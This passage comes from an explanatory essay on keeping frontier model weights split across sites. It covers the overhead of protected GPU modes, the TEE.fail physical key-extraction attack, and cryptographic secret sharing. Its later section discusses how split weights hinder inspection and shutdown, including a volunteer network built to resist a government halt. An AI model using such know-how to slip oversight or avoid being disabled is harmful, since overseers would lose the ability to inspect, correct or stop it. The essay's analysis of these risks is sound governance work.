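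The slowdown from protected mode depends on how much data leaves the chip. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, protected mode slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%. Training slows down more because the processors constantly exchange gradients. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that training on four Nvidia processors in protected mode took eight times as long on average. Newer Nvidia processors can encrypt the links between them in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown.

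A more basic problem is that the operator has physical possession of the machine. These protections work best for a customer who rents a server and worries about remote intruders or dishonest staff. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from the protected modes of current Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such keys can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the team showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protected mode. Intel and AMD do not promise that their processors will withstand such physical attacks.

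A government that owns its data centre has unlimited physical access and can spend far more than $1,000. Its partners could station inspectors there or seal the machines, but they would be relying on those inspectors or seals as much as on the encryption. They would also have to trust the manufacturer, whose keys make the signed statements valid, and the government with authority over that manufacturer.

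Protected hardware is more useful as an addition to splitting than as a replacement for it. An operator who defeats it at a site with a single stage gets only the layers the site would have had anyway, rather than the whole model, as they would at a site with a full copy. The hardware could also make it harder for a site to keep a record of matrices it has agreed to delete.

### Calculating with hidden weights

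Cryptography can hide the weights even from the machines that use them. In secret sharing, two sites might store a weight of 7 as 12 and −5. If the split is properly random, neither site learns anything about the weight from its own number. To multiply the weight by 3, each site triples its own number, and the results, 36 and −15, add up to 21.

Multiplication adds little overhead as long as one of the numbers is public. When both are secret, or when the model applies a nonlinear function, the sites have to exchange messages, and a language model would need such exchanges throughout every layer. Homomorphic encryption avoids these exchanges but makes the calculations far slower.

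Based on 2018 estimates that Martic and colleagues cite, the 67 days of computation for Llama 3 405B would grow to more than four years with secure multi-party computation and more than 180 years with homomorphic encryption. The methods have improved since then, but Long and colleagues still rule out cryptographic methods at scale because of their overhead, though they give no newer figures.

Secret sharing is much more practical for storage. Suppose the secret is 5, and someone draws a line that starts at height 5 and rises by 3 at each step. Three governments receive the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the secret, but one height alone is consistent with any starting point. Using a curve with more bends raises the number of governments needed to recover the secret. Nine governments could therefore store a checkpoint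 so that any six could recover it and any five would learn nothing, which handing out layers cannot achieve. Each government's share would be as large as the original file.

Anyone who recovers the file has the weights, which ends the protection. The partners could limit the damage by splitting each stage's checkpoint into its own set of shares. If a site burned down, they would recover only its layers, at the replacement site. They would have a backup abroad without leaving a usable copy there, although any group large enough to recover one stage could recover all of them.

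### Inspecting and disabling the model

Long and colleagues warn that if their method keeps everyone from having the complete weights, nobody can inspect or disable the model. Safety researchers could not look inside it for unwanted associations, and people who wanted to run a harmful service would have less reason to fear a takedown or a forensic investigation. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, with continuous measurement and open records so that outsiders can check its safety.

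This answers the objection for the model's behaviour, which the partners can test through the pipeline, but it is less convincing for the model's internal workings. Researchers who study these often record activations in many layers, change some of them and observe the effect on the output. The sites could run these experiments together, each on its own layers, but any partner could refuse, and an outside inspector could not work independently.

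Long argued in 2025 that a model trained this way would be far easier to audit than one whose developer publishes only the final weights. He has a point about the training process, since companies that publish weights often withhold the code and the training text. But anyone can study published weights without asking permission, and openness about the training does not replace that access.

Whether anyone can disable the model depends on how many parties hold each stage. A government that is the only holder of its stage can halt the model, or destroy it by deleting those layers and every backup. A volunteer network is designed to prevent this. Pluralis Research wants training to continue, though more slowly, even if a government suddenly revokes contracts for cloud processors. The network would be just as hard to stop if the government had good reason to intervene.

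*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* relies on distributed governance to manage this risk. That would work in an emergency only if the participants could quickly decide to stop and make the others comply. Pluralis-8B did not test this, because Pluralis could have ended the run alone, either by switching off the first or last stage or by no longer renewing the credentials that contributors' machines needed to stay connected.
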